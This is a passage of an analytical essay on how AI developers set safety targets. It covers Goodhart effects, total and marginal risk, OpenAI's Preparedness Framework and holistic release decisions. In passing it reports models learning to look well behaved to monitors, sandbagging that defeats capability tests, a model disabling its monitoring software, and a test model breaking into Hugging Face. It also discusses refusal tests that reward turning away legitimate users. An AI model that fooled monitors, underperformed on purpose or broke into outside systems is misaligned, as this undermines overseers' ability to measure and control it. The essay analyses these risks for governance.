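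A ceiling also pushes developers to optimize for the milestone that lifts it. If the ceiling rises once monitoring is good enough, every developer will want to raise its monitoring score, and Baker and colleagues have already shown how a model can learn to appear well behaved to a monitor. A cap on pretraining would also encourage developers to rely on reasoning just as reasoning becomes harder to read. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman explains that chain-of-thought monitoring may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

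### Signs that people are pursuing a metric for its own sake

The most reliable sign that a metric has stopped tracking its goal is a score that improves while a second measure of the same goal does not. Gao and colleagues could see the gold-standard score decline only because they had kept that standard out of training. A developer can do the same by reserving a test that no team trains on or uses to choose between models, and comparing its results with the main score at every release. If the main score rises by ten points and the reserved one stays flat, the model has probably become better at the main test without getting closer to the goal.

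Another sign is that harms build up that nobody measures. For example, a team reports the share of jailbreaks it stopped but cannot say how many ordinary users it turned away. Anthropic's first classifier would have looked excellent in a report that left out its 44% refusal rate on ordinary traffic.

Developers should also ask whether the score would have improved without new safety work. If last year's safety methods would have produced the same improvement on this year's larger model, the safety team can't take credit for it.

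A change in how a metric is measured is suspicious when it comes at a convenient time for the developer. A company under a perplexity limit might switch to a new tokenizer or test set just as it approaches the limit, or report a benchmark using less run-time compute than its customers use. There can be good reasons for any of these changes, and a developer that has them can publish results under both the old and new conditions.

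Sometimes a metric stops being useful because the only errors left are in the test itself. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 requests in a refusal test are harmless but were mislabelled as dangerous. A model with perfect judgment would score 99%. A team that raises the score from 99% to 100% is teaching the model to refuse people it should help, but will report the result as the company's best safety score so far.

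## Aiming to reduce total risk

A developer that aims at a single metric can meet its target while a danger outside the test grows. A total-risk target is supposed to cover every danger, whether or not anyone has a test for it. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that harm comes about by pathway *i* in a given year, and *s*ᵢ the severity of that harm. The total risk is then

*R* = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*s*ₙ.

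A pathway is one way a model can lead to harm. For example, a criminal group might use the model to write malware, or the model might disable the software that monitors it. The pathways must not overlap, or the same deaths will be counted twice.

### The case for adding up the risks

A developer that aims to reduce total risk can compare projects by how much expected harm each would prevent. Suppose a model has a 10% chance a year of contributing to a cyberattack that kills 200 people, and a 0.5% chance a year of contributing to a biological attack that kills 20,000. The expected deaths are 20 a year from the cyberattack and 100 a year from the biological attack. If the developer can take on only one project, halving the cyber risk would prevent 10 expected deaths a year, while cutting the biological risk by a fifth would prevent 20. A developer with a separate pass mark for each danger might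 well choose the cyber project, because halving a risk looks like a bigger improvement than cutting one by a fifth.

Total risk also includes harm that safety work shifts from one threat to another. If a filter on biology questions leads attackers to try chemical weapons instead, biological risk falls but chemical risk rises. The refusal rate on biology questions would reflect only the fall in biological risk.

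Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, OpenAI considers both components of total risk, the scale and the probability of harm, when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. But its example of severe harm is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. That example would not cover 1,000 deaths that a model contributed to one at a time, though a true total would include them all.

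Adding up risks also requires a common unit, and it is hard to find one that fits deaths, money and lost human control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling its most dangerous models, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If we read those thresholds as 2,000 casualties and $200 billion, and treat them as equally bad, each casualty equals $100 million in damage. The figures in the other document imply $20 million per death. OpenAI doesn't present either figure as an exchange rate, but a developer that added up its risks would have to choose one.

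Aiming to reduce total risk is meant to leave nothing out, but that depends on how complete the list of pathways to harm is and how accurately the risk of each is estimated. During testing in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. The company had listed the danger, but its estimate was too low to prompt a safeguard.

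### Whose risk counts

Before a developer can total the risk, it has to decide whose risk to include. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone will use a company's model to cause a disaster. If the company withdrew the model, some would-be attackers would switch to rival models, so the world's yearly risk would fall only from 4% to 3.7%. The company's absolute risk is 1%, its marginal risk is 0.3 percentage points, and the world's risk is 4%.

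A company that wants to lower its absolute risk will strengthen its own safeguards, even if attackers can easily go elsewhere. If it wants to lower its marginal risk, it may decide that the same safeguards are not worthwhile. If it wants to lower the world's total risk, it might do the most good by giving its monitoring software to competitors.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys how the forum's six members, all large AI developers, were deciding what to compare new models with as of June 2025. Comparing each new model with the tools that existed at a fixed date gives a clear and consistent standard. However, that standard may hold a developer back if its rivals use weaker safeguards, and it ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. A developer can instead compare the model with whatever is available now.

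| Developer | What it compared a model with, and how rivals could affect the result |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Publicly available research and existing tools |
| Anthropic | The situation in 2023, though it could reconsider the required safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google | Could relax security for a model no more capable than widely available ones that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks |
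| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including rivals' frontier models |
| Microsoft | Currently available tools and information, including freely downloadable models |
| OpenAI | Tools available in about 2021, though it could adjust safeguards if a rival released a comparable system with weaker ones |

A rival's release could change the baseline at Meta and Microsoft without anyone deciding to relax a rule, whereas somebody at OpenAI and Anthropic had to make that decision, and outsiders can question it.

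A moving baseline leads to what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose five developers each promise to add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, and each releases a model that adds 0.3. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.997⁵, or about 1.5%, three times the limit each developer promised. If each developer adds an equally risky model every year and keeps the old ones in use, the chance in the third year is 1 − 0.997¹⁵, or about 4.4%. Every developer has still kept its promise, because the previous years' models are now part of the baseline.

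An industry-wide limit of 0.5 points would prevent this, but only one of the five developers could then release its model. Letting the first to finish release its model would reward haste. Equal shares of 0.1 points would require every developer to cut its risk by two thirds, and a sixth developer would reduce everyone's share further. No developer can impose either arrangement on the others.

Marginal risk is even more misleading when models can replace one another. Suppose an attacker needs one capable model and five are available. Withdrawing any one changes nothing, so each developer can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, yet withdrawing all five would remove the risk. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued about such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm. On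 that view, a developer should also ask what would happen if everyone in its position did the same.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The most explicit use of marginal risk is a clause in the Preparedness Framework. The framework sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model with "High" capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise those risks before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of threat, so it also needs safeguards during development.

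The clause applies if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only on three conditions:

- it assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

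OpenAI's announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that releases such a system, so the clause itself is somewhat broader.

The argument for the clause is that a rival's release reduces what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. Suppose the safeguards stop 100 would-be attackers a year. A rival then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, and 90 of those people switch to it. OpenAI's safeguards now prevent only 10 attacks a year but still turn away as many legitimate researchers as before. If the aim is to reduce total harm, the company has a reason to put some of that effort elsewhere. Stating the conditions in advance is also better than quietly lowering a standard under pressure.

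Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

One objection is that the clause lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standard. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 9 on a scale from 0 to 10 and a rival's rated 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent a drop that large, but OpenAI does not quantify "meaningfully", so a small increase in risk might pass. The Frontier Model Forum says OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this condition is met, but the framework uses those words only for the rival's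 conduct. It requires OpenAI only to "assess" the effect on overall risk.

It may also be hard to confirm what a rival has done, as OpenAI acknowledged in its November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. If OpenAI takes the requirement of rigorous confirmation seriously, it will rarely be able to use the clause, except when the rival's model is free for anyone to download and test.

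The argument from switching also works only for misuse. An attacker who can use a rival's model has less need of OpenAI's. But if a rival's model escapes its developer's control, OpenAI's model is no less likely to do the same, and the two risks add up. The clause doesn't distinguish between misuse and loss of control, and it covers AI self-improvement, where loss of control is a central concern. It also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves or withdraws its system.

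Rivals affect OpenAI's decisions even without the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. None of the three conditions applies to that judgment, so an outsider who waited for OpenAI to announce an adjustment could miss a gradual change in what the group considers sufficient.

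OpenAI's most prominent decisions in 2026 went the other way. Besides pausing training, the company held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because OpenAI needed more time to meet its own safety standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Constantin reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026, so the clause may change. Anthropic changed its commitment to pause in 2026, moving towards considering its rivals.

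### When the remotest harm decides everything

A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths amounts to 10 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 8,000. A developer that faces both dangers and aims to reduce total expected deaths should therefore treat extinction as 800 times as important. Halving the 1% risk would lower the total by 5 out of 8,010, or 0.06%.

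But the one-in-a-million figure is a guess. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take about 3 million years without an extinction to show from experience alone that the yearly probability is below one in a million. Revising the guess from 1.0 to 0.9 in a million lowers the total by 800 expected deaths, 160 times the effect of halving the smaller danger. Goodhart's law therefore applies to this total as it does to test scores, because a team judged by the total can improve its results far more by revising an estimate than by making anything safer.

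Extinction still deserves serious attention. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and the median respondent put the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 5%. At that probability, extinction rightly dominates the total. But 5% is 50,000 times one in a million, and a developer cannot use a total that can vary by that much to judge whether it has done enough.

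### Maxipok

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that avoiding extreme outcomes should take priority. He proposed a rule called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its potential.

His argument depends on counting people who do not exist yet. If Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the probability of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 10⁸ expected lives, a hundred times as many as saving a million people for certain.

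If future people count, a much smaller probability of extinction can outweigh ordinary harm. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, extinction matters more than a danger expected to cause 10 deaths if its probability exceeds about 1 in 800 million. If 10¹⁶ future lives count, that threshold falls to 1 in a quadrillion.

At that scale, a developer can't tell whether a decision raises or lowers total risk. Publishing a new safety technique might prevent a catastrophe, or it might help a reckless rival build a dangerous system sooner. If the net effect is one in a quadrillion, nobody can tell whether it is good or bad, so adding up the effects doesn't help the developer decide whether to publish. This is a more serious problem than not knowing the size of a benefit, because a developer can still act on a benefit of unknown size.

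Maxipok also does not distinguish between outcomes that avoid catastrophe. Suppose two monitoring systems reduce existential risk equally, but one reads every user's private messages. Taken literally, the rule gives a developer no reason to prefer the other. Bostrom accepts that humanity has other moral aims and calls maxipok a rule of thumb. A developer that uses it that way needs some other basis for deciding when to make an exception.

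### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Rejecting arguments that rest on tiny probabilities can mean refusing an exchange that seems worth making. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show this in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) with the example of a dying person who has a ticket that guarantees one more year of life. Someone offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then to exchange that for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange seems worth making because it multiplies the length of life by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by only a thousandth. But after 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any extra life.

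Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory of how to compare such gambles must have one of three flaws:

- It is reckless: it gives up a certain good for a minuscule chance of something vast enough. Philosophers also call this fanaticism.
- It is timid: at some point it refuses to accept even a slightly lower probability, however much larger the prize.
- It is inconsistent in its rankings: it prefers each ticket to the one before, but doesn't prefer the last ticket to the first.

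A developer that simply adds up expected harm is reckless in this sense. One that ignores every risk below one in a million is timid. If it makes 10,000 decisions in a year, each with a 0.9-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, it will ignore every one of those risks, although they add up to about 0.9%. It can also get a risk below the cut-off by describing one pathway as several. A cut-off is safer when it applies to the combined risk of a year's decisions.

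The paradox is less of a problem for a developer that counts only people alive today, because the stakes are then capped at about 8 billion deaths. Going from 1,000 deaths to 8 billion takes only about seven tenfold steps, and if each step lowers the probability by a thousandth of its value, the total reduction is less than 1%. A single guess can still dominate the developer's estimate of total risk, but the developer will never have to pursue a one-in-10²¹ chance.

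*Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*, a 2011 essay by Holden Karnofsky, argues that people should combine a rough estimate with what they already believed, and that the rougher the estimate, the less it should change their minds. The formula for regressional Goodhart expresses the same idea. If the variance of the error is 99 times the variance of the true values, the expected true value is only 1% as far from the average as the estimate is. This lets a developer give a wild guess little weight without ignoring small probabilities altogether. However, the formula assumes normal distributions, and catastrophes are a standard example of something with a heavier tail.

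### Karnofsky's argument against maximisation

Karnofsky later argued more broadly, in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), that anyone who maximises one thing will by default neglect everything else, including things whose importance they haven't noticed. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources available. He thought maximising would be reasonable only for people who were very confident they had chosen the right thing to maximise, and that nobody is that confident about "good". He thought the movement mostly avoided trouble because its members were more moderate in practice than its central idea suggested.

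Two months later, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been one of the movement's largest donors. Earlier that year, the economist Tyler Cowen had asked him on a podcast about a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said, with some caveats, that he would take it repeatedly. After ten rounds, the expected value would be about 1.2 times the world's starting value, but the chance that the world still existed would be about 0.1%. His case shows that some people act on such reasoning without the moderation Karnofsky was counting on, though it can't show that maximising caused the fraud.

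The argument applies to AI safety because a developer can be as unsure about the right definition of harm as an altruist is about the right definition of good. A developer that counts only deaths will give up privacy, access to useful tools and fair treatment of users whenever that reduces expected deaths, even by a fraction of one. It could add those losses to the total, but it would have to decide how much weight to give each one, and the total would still omit any losses nobody had thought of.

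### Risk cannot fall below zero

Defenders of a total-risk target can reply that reducing risk is different from maximising good, because risk can't fall below zero, while the amount of good has no upper limit. Suppose each round of safety work removes 90% of the remaining risk. If the risk starts at 1%, the first round removes 0.9 percentage points, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. At some point, another round removes too little risk to justify the effort.

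The reply is stronger than it looks. Suppose the risk after *x* units of effort is *r*₀*e*^(−*kx*), where *r*₀ is the starting risk and *k* is the rate at which effort reduces it. If a catastrophe would cost *V*, measured in the same units as effort, the developer should minimise

*V* *r*₀ *e*^(−*kx*) + *x*.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best amount of effort:

*x* = ln(*k* *V* *r*₀) / *k*.

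If each round of safety work removes 90% of the remaining risk, the amount of work worth doing grows only with the logarithm of the stakes. If one developer thinks a catastrophe would be a million times worse than another does, it should do only six more rounds. Two people could therefore disagree enormously about the value of future generations and still agree fairly closely on a safety budget.

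The result depends on how quickly the work reduces risk. If the remaining risk is *r*₀/(1 + *kx*) instead, each round of work achieves much less than the one before, and the best amount of effort grows roughly with the square root of *V*. A million-fold increase in the stakes then calls for about a thousand times as much work. Nobody knows which curve AI safety work follows. The resources it uses are easier to measure than its benefits. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed, and the company now requires it for all reinforcement learning on its most capable models.

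An instruction to reduce risk "as far as possible" also gives developers no reason to stop when returns diminish. It sets no limit on effort, so even a reduction of 0.0009 points counts. British safety law addresses this through ALARP, the rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable.

Some risk may also remain however hard the developer works. Suppose no known safeguard can bring a model's risk of catastrophe below 0.1%. With 8 billion lives at stake, that is 8 million expected deaths, and the developer can avoid them only by not building the model. A developer that counts only harm will always reach this conclusion, because a model that doesn't exist can't hurt anyone. To justify building the model, the developer has to count what people would lose without it, such as medicines that would go undiscovered. It would then be weighing benefits against risks rather than just reducing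 total risk.

Sometimes a developer should not build a system at all. In its November statement, OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control over its future. The statement doesn't specify what chance of losing control would be too high. The commitment rules out building superintelligence altogether if any chance is too high, but it permits a great deal if the company can accept a chance it considers small enough.

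### "The world is safer if we lead"

A developer that considers total risk to the world, instead of only the risk it creates, can reach the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's 2018 charter said that the company had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to address AI's effects on society. Anthropic describes its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. This argument has some merit, because a leading developer can show that a safeguard works and study dangers that appear first in the most capable models.

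The argument sets no fixed limit on how much danger the leader may create. Suppose a company thinks the world faces a 20% risk of catastrophe without it, and that by leading it would reduce the risk from its rivals by 5 percentage points. It can then add 4.9 points of its own and still claim to have made the world safer. If it raises that estimate to 8 points, it can add 7.9. Nobody can check either estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had stayed out.

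The zero bound offers no protection here, because a company that prevents more harm than it causes has negative marginal risk. The lowest possible value is minus the entire risk that its rivals pose, so the more reckless the company believes they are, the more danger it can justify creating itself. Its rivals can reason the same way about it, although only one company can lead.

### Zero accidents on British building sites

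Many large British construction companies made zero their official safety target, adopting policies with names such as "zero harm" or "mission zero". Sherratt (2014) noted in *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry* that such a target might inspire some workers and alienate others, who feel that zero is unattainable in a dangerous trade.

In *UK construction safety*, Sherratt and Dainty (2017) compared companies' policies with four years of accident records from the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator. They found that people on sites with a zero policy were slightly more likely to suffer a fatal or life-changing accident. They called this a possible "zero paradox" but advised treating it with caution. They also suggested that zero policies might discourage companies from learning and innovating.

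Neucom, an accident-investigation firm, reports the study's figures in its critique *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety in Construction* (2020). The researchers sampled 20 of the largest contractors by turnover and sorted them by what their websites said about safety.

| | Zero policy | No zero policy |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 11 |
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Major injuries | 214 | 135 |
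| Deaths and major injuries per £1 billion of turnover | 7 | 6 |

A difference of this size could easily be chance. If accidents occur independently and the rates are exactly 7 and 6, the 95% confidence interval for their ratio runs from about 0.94 to 1.45, which includes 1, meaning no difference. The gap in deaths is larger but rests on only four deaths, all at the zero companies. The accident rates imply that these companies did about 58% of the work by turnover, so the chance of all four deaths happening there by luck alone is 0.58⁴, or about 11%.

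Neucom also disputes how the researchers sorted the companies. It believes that three of the four deaths occurred at Laing O'Rourke, a contractor whose board had signed up to a zero programme but which, in Neucom's view, had not put it into practice on many sites. Moving that company would leave one death in the zero group and three in the other. Neucom is hardly neutral, since it regards a commitment to a suitably defined zero as the only acceptable approach, and it had to infer which companies were in the study. But its main point is sound, because the researchers relied on what companies promised on their websites and could not tell what happened on site.

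Turnover is also a crude proxy for hours worked, and companies that do more dangerous work may be more likely to adopt a zero policy. The study therefore doesn't show that aiming for zero makes building sites more dangerous. But the companies with a zero policy had no visible advantage in serious accidents, which weakens the claim that an absolute target produces better results.

The comparison with AI is also limited because any injury, from a cut finger to a death, breaks a zero-accident record, whereas a total-risk target weights each harm by its severity. An AI developer would have the construction companies' problem only if it treated every incident as an equal failure. Its staff might then spend their time on rude chatbot replies, which happen every day, and fail to examine a much more serious danger.

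### Signs that risk reduction has lost its limit

A developer can recalculate last year's risk with this year's assumptions to check whether its total fell because of safety work or because someone changed an estimate. If the reported total fell from 8,010 expected deaths to 7,210 but last year's recalculated figure is also 7,210, the changed estimates account for the whole drop.

It also helps to ask the people in charge what findings would lead them to stop work on a safeguard or to stop building a model. If no finding would end their work on a safeguard, they are pursuing safety without limit. People who can't say what would make them stop building a model have probably accepted some version of the argument that the world is safer if they lead.

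Readers of a marginal risk estimate should watch its baseline. A developer that updates the baseline just before a release, and only in the direction that makes its own model look safer, is using its rivals as an excuse. It should publish the model's absolute risk next to the marginal figure, so that readers can see how much of the improvement came from other companies' behaviour.

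## Aiming at several goals weighed together

Under a holistic target, people judge in each case whether a model does well enough on all the goals together. The developer doesn't need an exchange rate between deaths, money and lost privacy, as it would if it added up its risks.

Large developers already do some of this. OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, but under its Preparedness Framework the decision also rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Google DeepMind (2025) describes "holistic assessments" that include an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave, around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists them as faithfulness to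 human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. These values will sometimes conflict. For example, a frank answer about how a poison works is honest but may help a poisoner.

### The case for keeping goals apart

Some goals cannot be measured. For example, a developer may want people to be able to understand and overrule its systems ten years from now, but no test this year can show whether they will be able to. If the developer combines its goals into a single score, it must either leave this one out or assign it an arbitrary number. A committee can give the goal weight without a number, much as a doctor considers a patient's dignity when choosing a treatment.

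Other goals can be measured, but there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other. Suppose a safety lead cannot decide between model A, which resists misuse better, and model B, which protects privacy better. The lead could learn that A resists misuse slightly better than the tests had shown and still be unable to choose. If the two models had been exactly equal in value, that small improvement would have made A the better choice. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz treated this indecision after a small improvement as the mark of incommensurable options, meaning that neither option is better than the other and they are not equal.

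An economist would reply that the lead still has to release one of the models, and that each decision implies an exchange rate between misuse resistance and usefulness. If the developer gives up one point of misuse resistance for five points of usefulness in March, but refuses to give up one point for ten in June, it has contradicted itself. A developer that always reaches a decision and never contradicts itself behaves as if it had a single scale, even if no one has written it down.

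The reply shows that holistic decisions can be inconsistent and that someone should compare them, but it doesn't provide a scale that everyone accepts. Committee members who would never agree on how much weight to give privacy can often agree to delay a particular release, some because of privacy risks and others because of possible misuse.

### Four ways to combine the same scores

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to replace its current model with a new one. The developer scores both models from 0 to 100 on four goals and has set a minimum score for each goal.

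| Goal | Current model | New model | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting misuse | 90 | 88 | 85 |
| Honesty | 70 | 85 | 65 |
| Privacy | 80 | 62 | 65 |
| Usefulness | 60 | 90 | 50 |

With a weighted sum, the developer multiplies each score by the importance of its goal and adds the results. If misuse counts for 40% and the other goals for 20% each, the new model scores

0.4 × 88 + 0.2 × 85 + 0.2 × 62 + 0.2 × 90 = 82.6,

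while the current one scores 78.0, so the developer switches. But if privacy also counts for 40%, and honesty and usefulness for 10% each, the new model scores 77.5 and the current one 81.0.

A weighted sum also lets strength in one area make up for a serious weakness in another. With the original weights, a model that scored only 50 on misuse and 100 on everything else would total 80 and rank above the current model. A weighted sum can also prevent a balanced model from ever ranking first. Suppose one model scores 100 and 0 on two goals, a second scores 0 and 100, and a third scores 45 on both. Under any weights, the third model totals 45, while at least one of the others totals 50 or more.

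Under strict priority, the developer ranks its goals and considers a lower one only if the models tie on every goal above it. If misuse resistance comes first, the developer keeps the current model, which scores 90 to the new model's 88, despite the new model's 15-point gain in honesty and 30-point gain in usefulness. But if each misuse score comes from 1,000 test requests, a two-point gap is only about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. The developer could treat gaps of less than three points as ties, but then each new model could score two points below the last and still satisfy the rule. After ten such releases, misuse resistance would have fallen by 20 points.

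If each goal has a minimum standard, the developer rejects the new model because its privacy score of 62 is below the minimum of 65. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certification scheme that uses this rule by default for high-risk systems. The scheme would score each system on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and approve it only if its lowest score reached the threshold. Where human safety is at stake, the lower end of each score's confidence interval would also have to reach the threshold. Saparning compares this to aviation, where a mechanically sound aircraft can be grounded because its documents are not in order. The scheme also allows strict priority among goals for national security systems and weighted sums for low-risk office uses.

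With minimum standards, the developer knows when to stop, and strengths can't hide a dangerous weakness. But the developer considers only how each score compares with its minimum. It would release a model that barely met all four minimums but hold back one that scored 100 on everything except privacy, where its 64 fell below the minimum.

A committee using overall judgment would ask why the privacy score fell. It might find that the new model stores conversations for 30 days to remember its users. The committee could then approve the release on condition that the developer turns this memory off unless a user asks for it. The same scores have now led to four different decisions: release the new model, keep the old one, hold the new one until its privacy improves, or release it with memory off by default.

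Overall judgment looks the most sensible in this example, partly because the committee found a convenient explanation, but research on expert judgment is less favorable. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) reviewed 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula or fixed rule. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies. Those studies concerned outcomes that researchers could observe and count, unlike AI catastrophes, for which nobody can fit a reliable formula. A developer can still calculate a weighted sum before its committee meets and ask the members to explain any departure from it.

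### How a risk gets onto the list

However a developer combines its goals, it can't weigh one that nobody has listed. OpenAI uses five criteria to choose what it calls Tracked Categories, the abilities that it tests for and prepares safeguards against. A risk has to meet all five:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the AI ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
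- Severe: the harm would be large enough to meet the framework's definition of severe harm.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost, or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

Three areas qualified in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI placed five others in "Research Categories", which have no capability thresholds of their own. These are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

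Measurability is a reasonable requirement because a capability threshold triggers safeguards only if someone can tell when a model has reached it. Without some requirement of this kind, the list could also grow indefinitely. Fortune reported that several safety experts welcomed the clearer categories.

The condition tends to leave out the risks that interfere with measurement. A model that is good at sandbagging will do badly on the tests meant to reveal what it can do, so the better it gets at it, the harder it is to justify a threshold. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also mentions physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, but the lack of access only limits what OpenAI can find out and doesn't affect how dangerous the weapons are. OpenAI decided that long-range autonomy, which includes carrying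 out something like a cyberattack without human direction, was not ready to be a Tracked Category. Fifteen months later, one of its models broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's framework partly addresses these areas. For example, it suggests requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model combines long-range autonomy with High capability in a tracked area. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI can assume the highest ability consistent with the evidence. But these responses mostly depend on the Tracked Categories. In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the whole approach applies only to specific, named and measurable threats.

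Persuasion is the best-known risk to have left the list, though measurability was probably not the main reason. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, graded persuasion from low to critical, like every other tracked risk. OpenAI removed it in 2025, saying that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and often needed solutions from society as a whole. The company said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In May 2026, persuasion returned under a narrower name, "harmful manipulation", in the OpenAI framework written to satisfy Californian and European law.

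Andrew Maynard, who studies the risks of new technologies, opens *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human, 2026) with this history. The paper, which he rewrote from a draft by Anthropic's Fable 5, compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He identifies four filters that determine which risks companies include when they write their own lists: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. He calls the risks left out "orphan risks", and the gap between a company's own list and the one regulators ask for the "safety differential". He sees little evidence that manipulation suddenly became more likely between OpenAI's two documents, and says instead that regulators had begun to influence the list.

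Published documents are only partial evidence of what companies do, since OpenAI kept investigating influence operations while persuasion was off its list. Maynard also finds manipulation missing from most voluntary frameworks, but not all. Still, his filters explain why slow, widespread harms so rarely appear. Suppose a popular model makes a hundred million people slightly worse at judging evidence. No single incident would meet OpenAI's severity threshold. The harm would not be instantaneous, and at any given moment people could in theory still remedy it.

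OpenAI may change these criteria as it rewrites the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the rewrite began as OpenAI's models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023. OpenAI could keep a risk it has no measure for on the list by attaching a different duty to it, such as having a named person report before each release on what they looked for and found.

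### When only some of the work earns a reward

A goal can also be on the list and still get no attention. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A reward for the measured tasks makes the employee work harder on them, but it also gives the employee a reason to spend less time on the others, because that time earns no bonus.

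Suppose a safety team divides its week between blocking known jailbreaks and looking for new kinds of failure, and the company can measure only the jailbreak work. An extra hour on known jailbreaks is worth $100 to the company, and an extra hour of searching is worth $150. The company offers a bonus for blocked jailbreaks. The team responds by spending ten more hours on jailbreaks and, because people get tired, eight fewer hours searching. The company gains $1,000 from the extra jailbreak work but loses $1,200 from the reduced searching, so it is worse off even though its jailbreak figures improve.

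The best size of bonus depends on how much work it displaces. Let *B*₁ be the value of another hour of measured work, *B*₂ the value of another hour of unmeasured work, and *d* the unmeasured hours lost for each measured hour gained. If the measurement is exact, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best reward per measured hour reduces to

*B*₁ − *d* *B*₂.

With the team's figures, *d* is 0.8 and the result is 100 − 120 = −$20, so the company should pay no bonus. If the team gave up only four hours of searching for every ten hours gained, *d* would be 0.4 and the best reward would be $40. Paying the full $100 would still be a mistake, because some of the added hours would cost the team more than $40 each in effort, and each is worth only $40 after subtracting the lost searching. Noise in the measurement lowers the best reward further, because people who dislike risk want compensation for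 a bonus that depends partly on luck.

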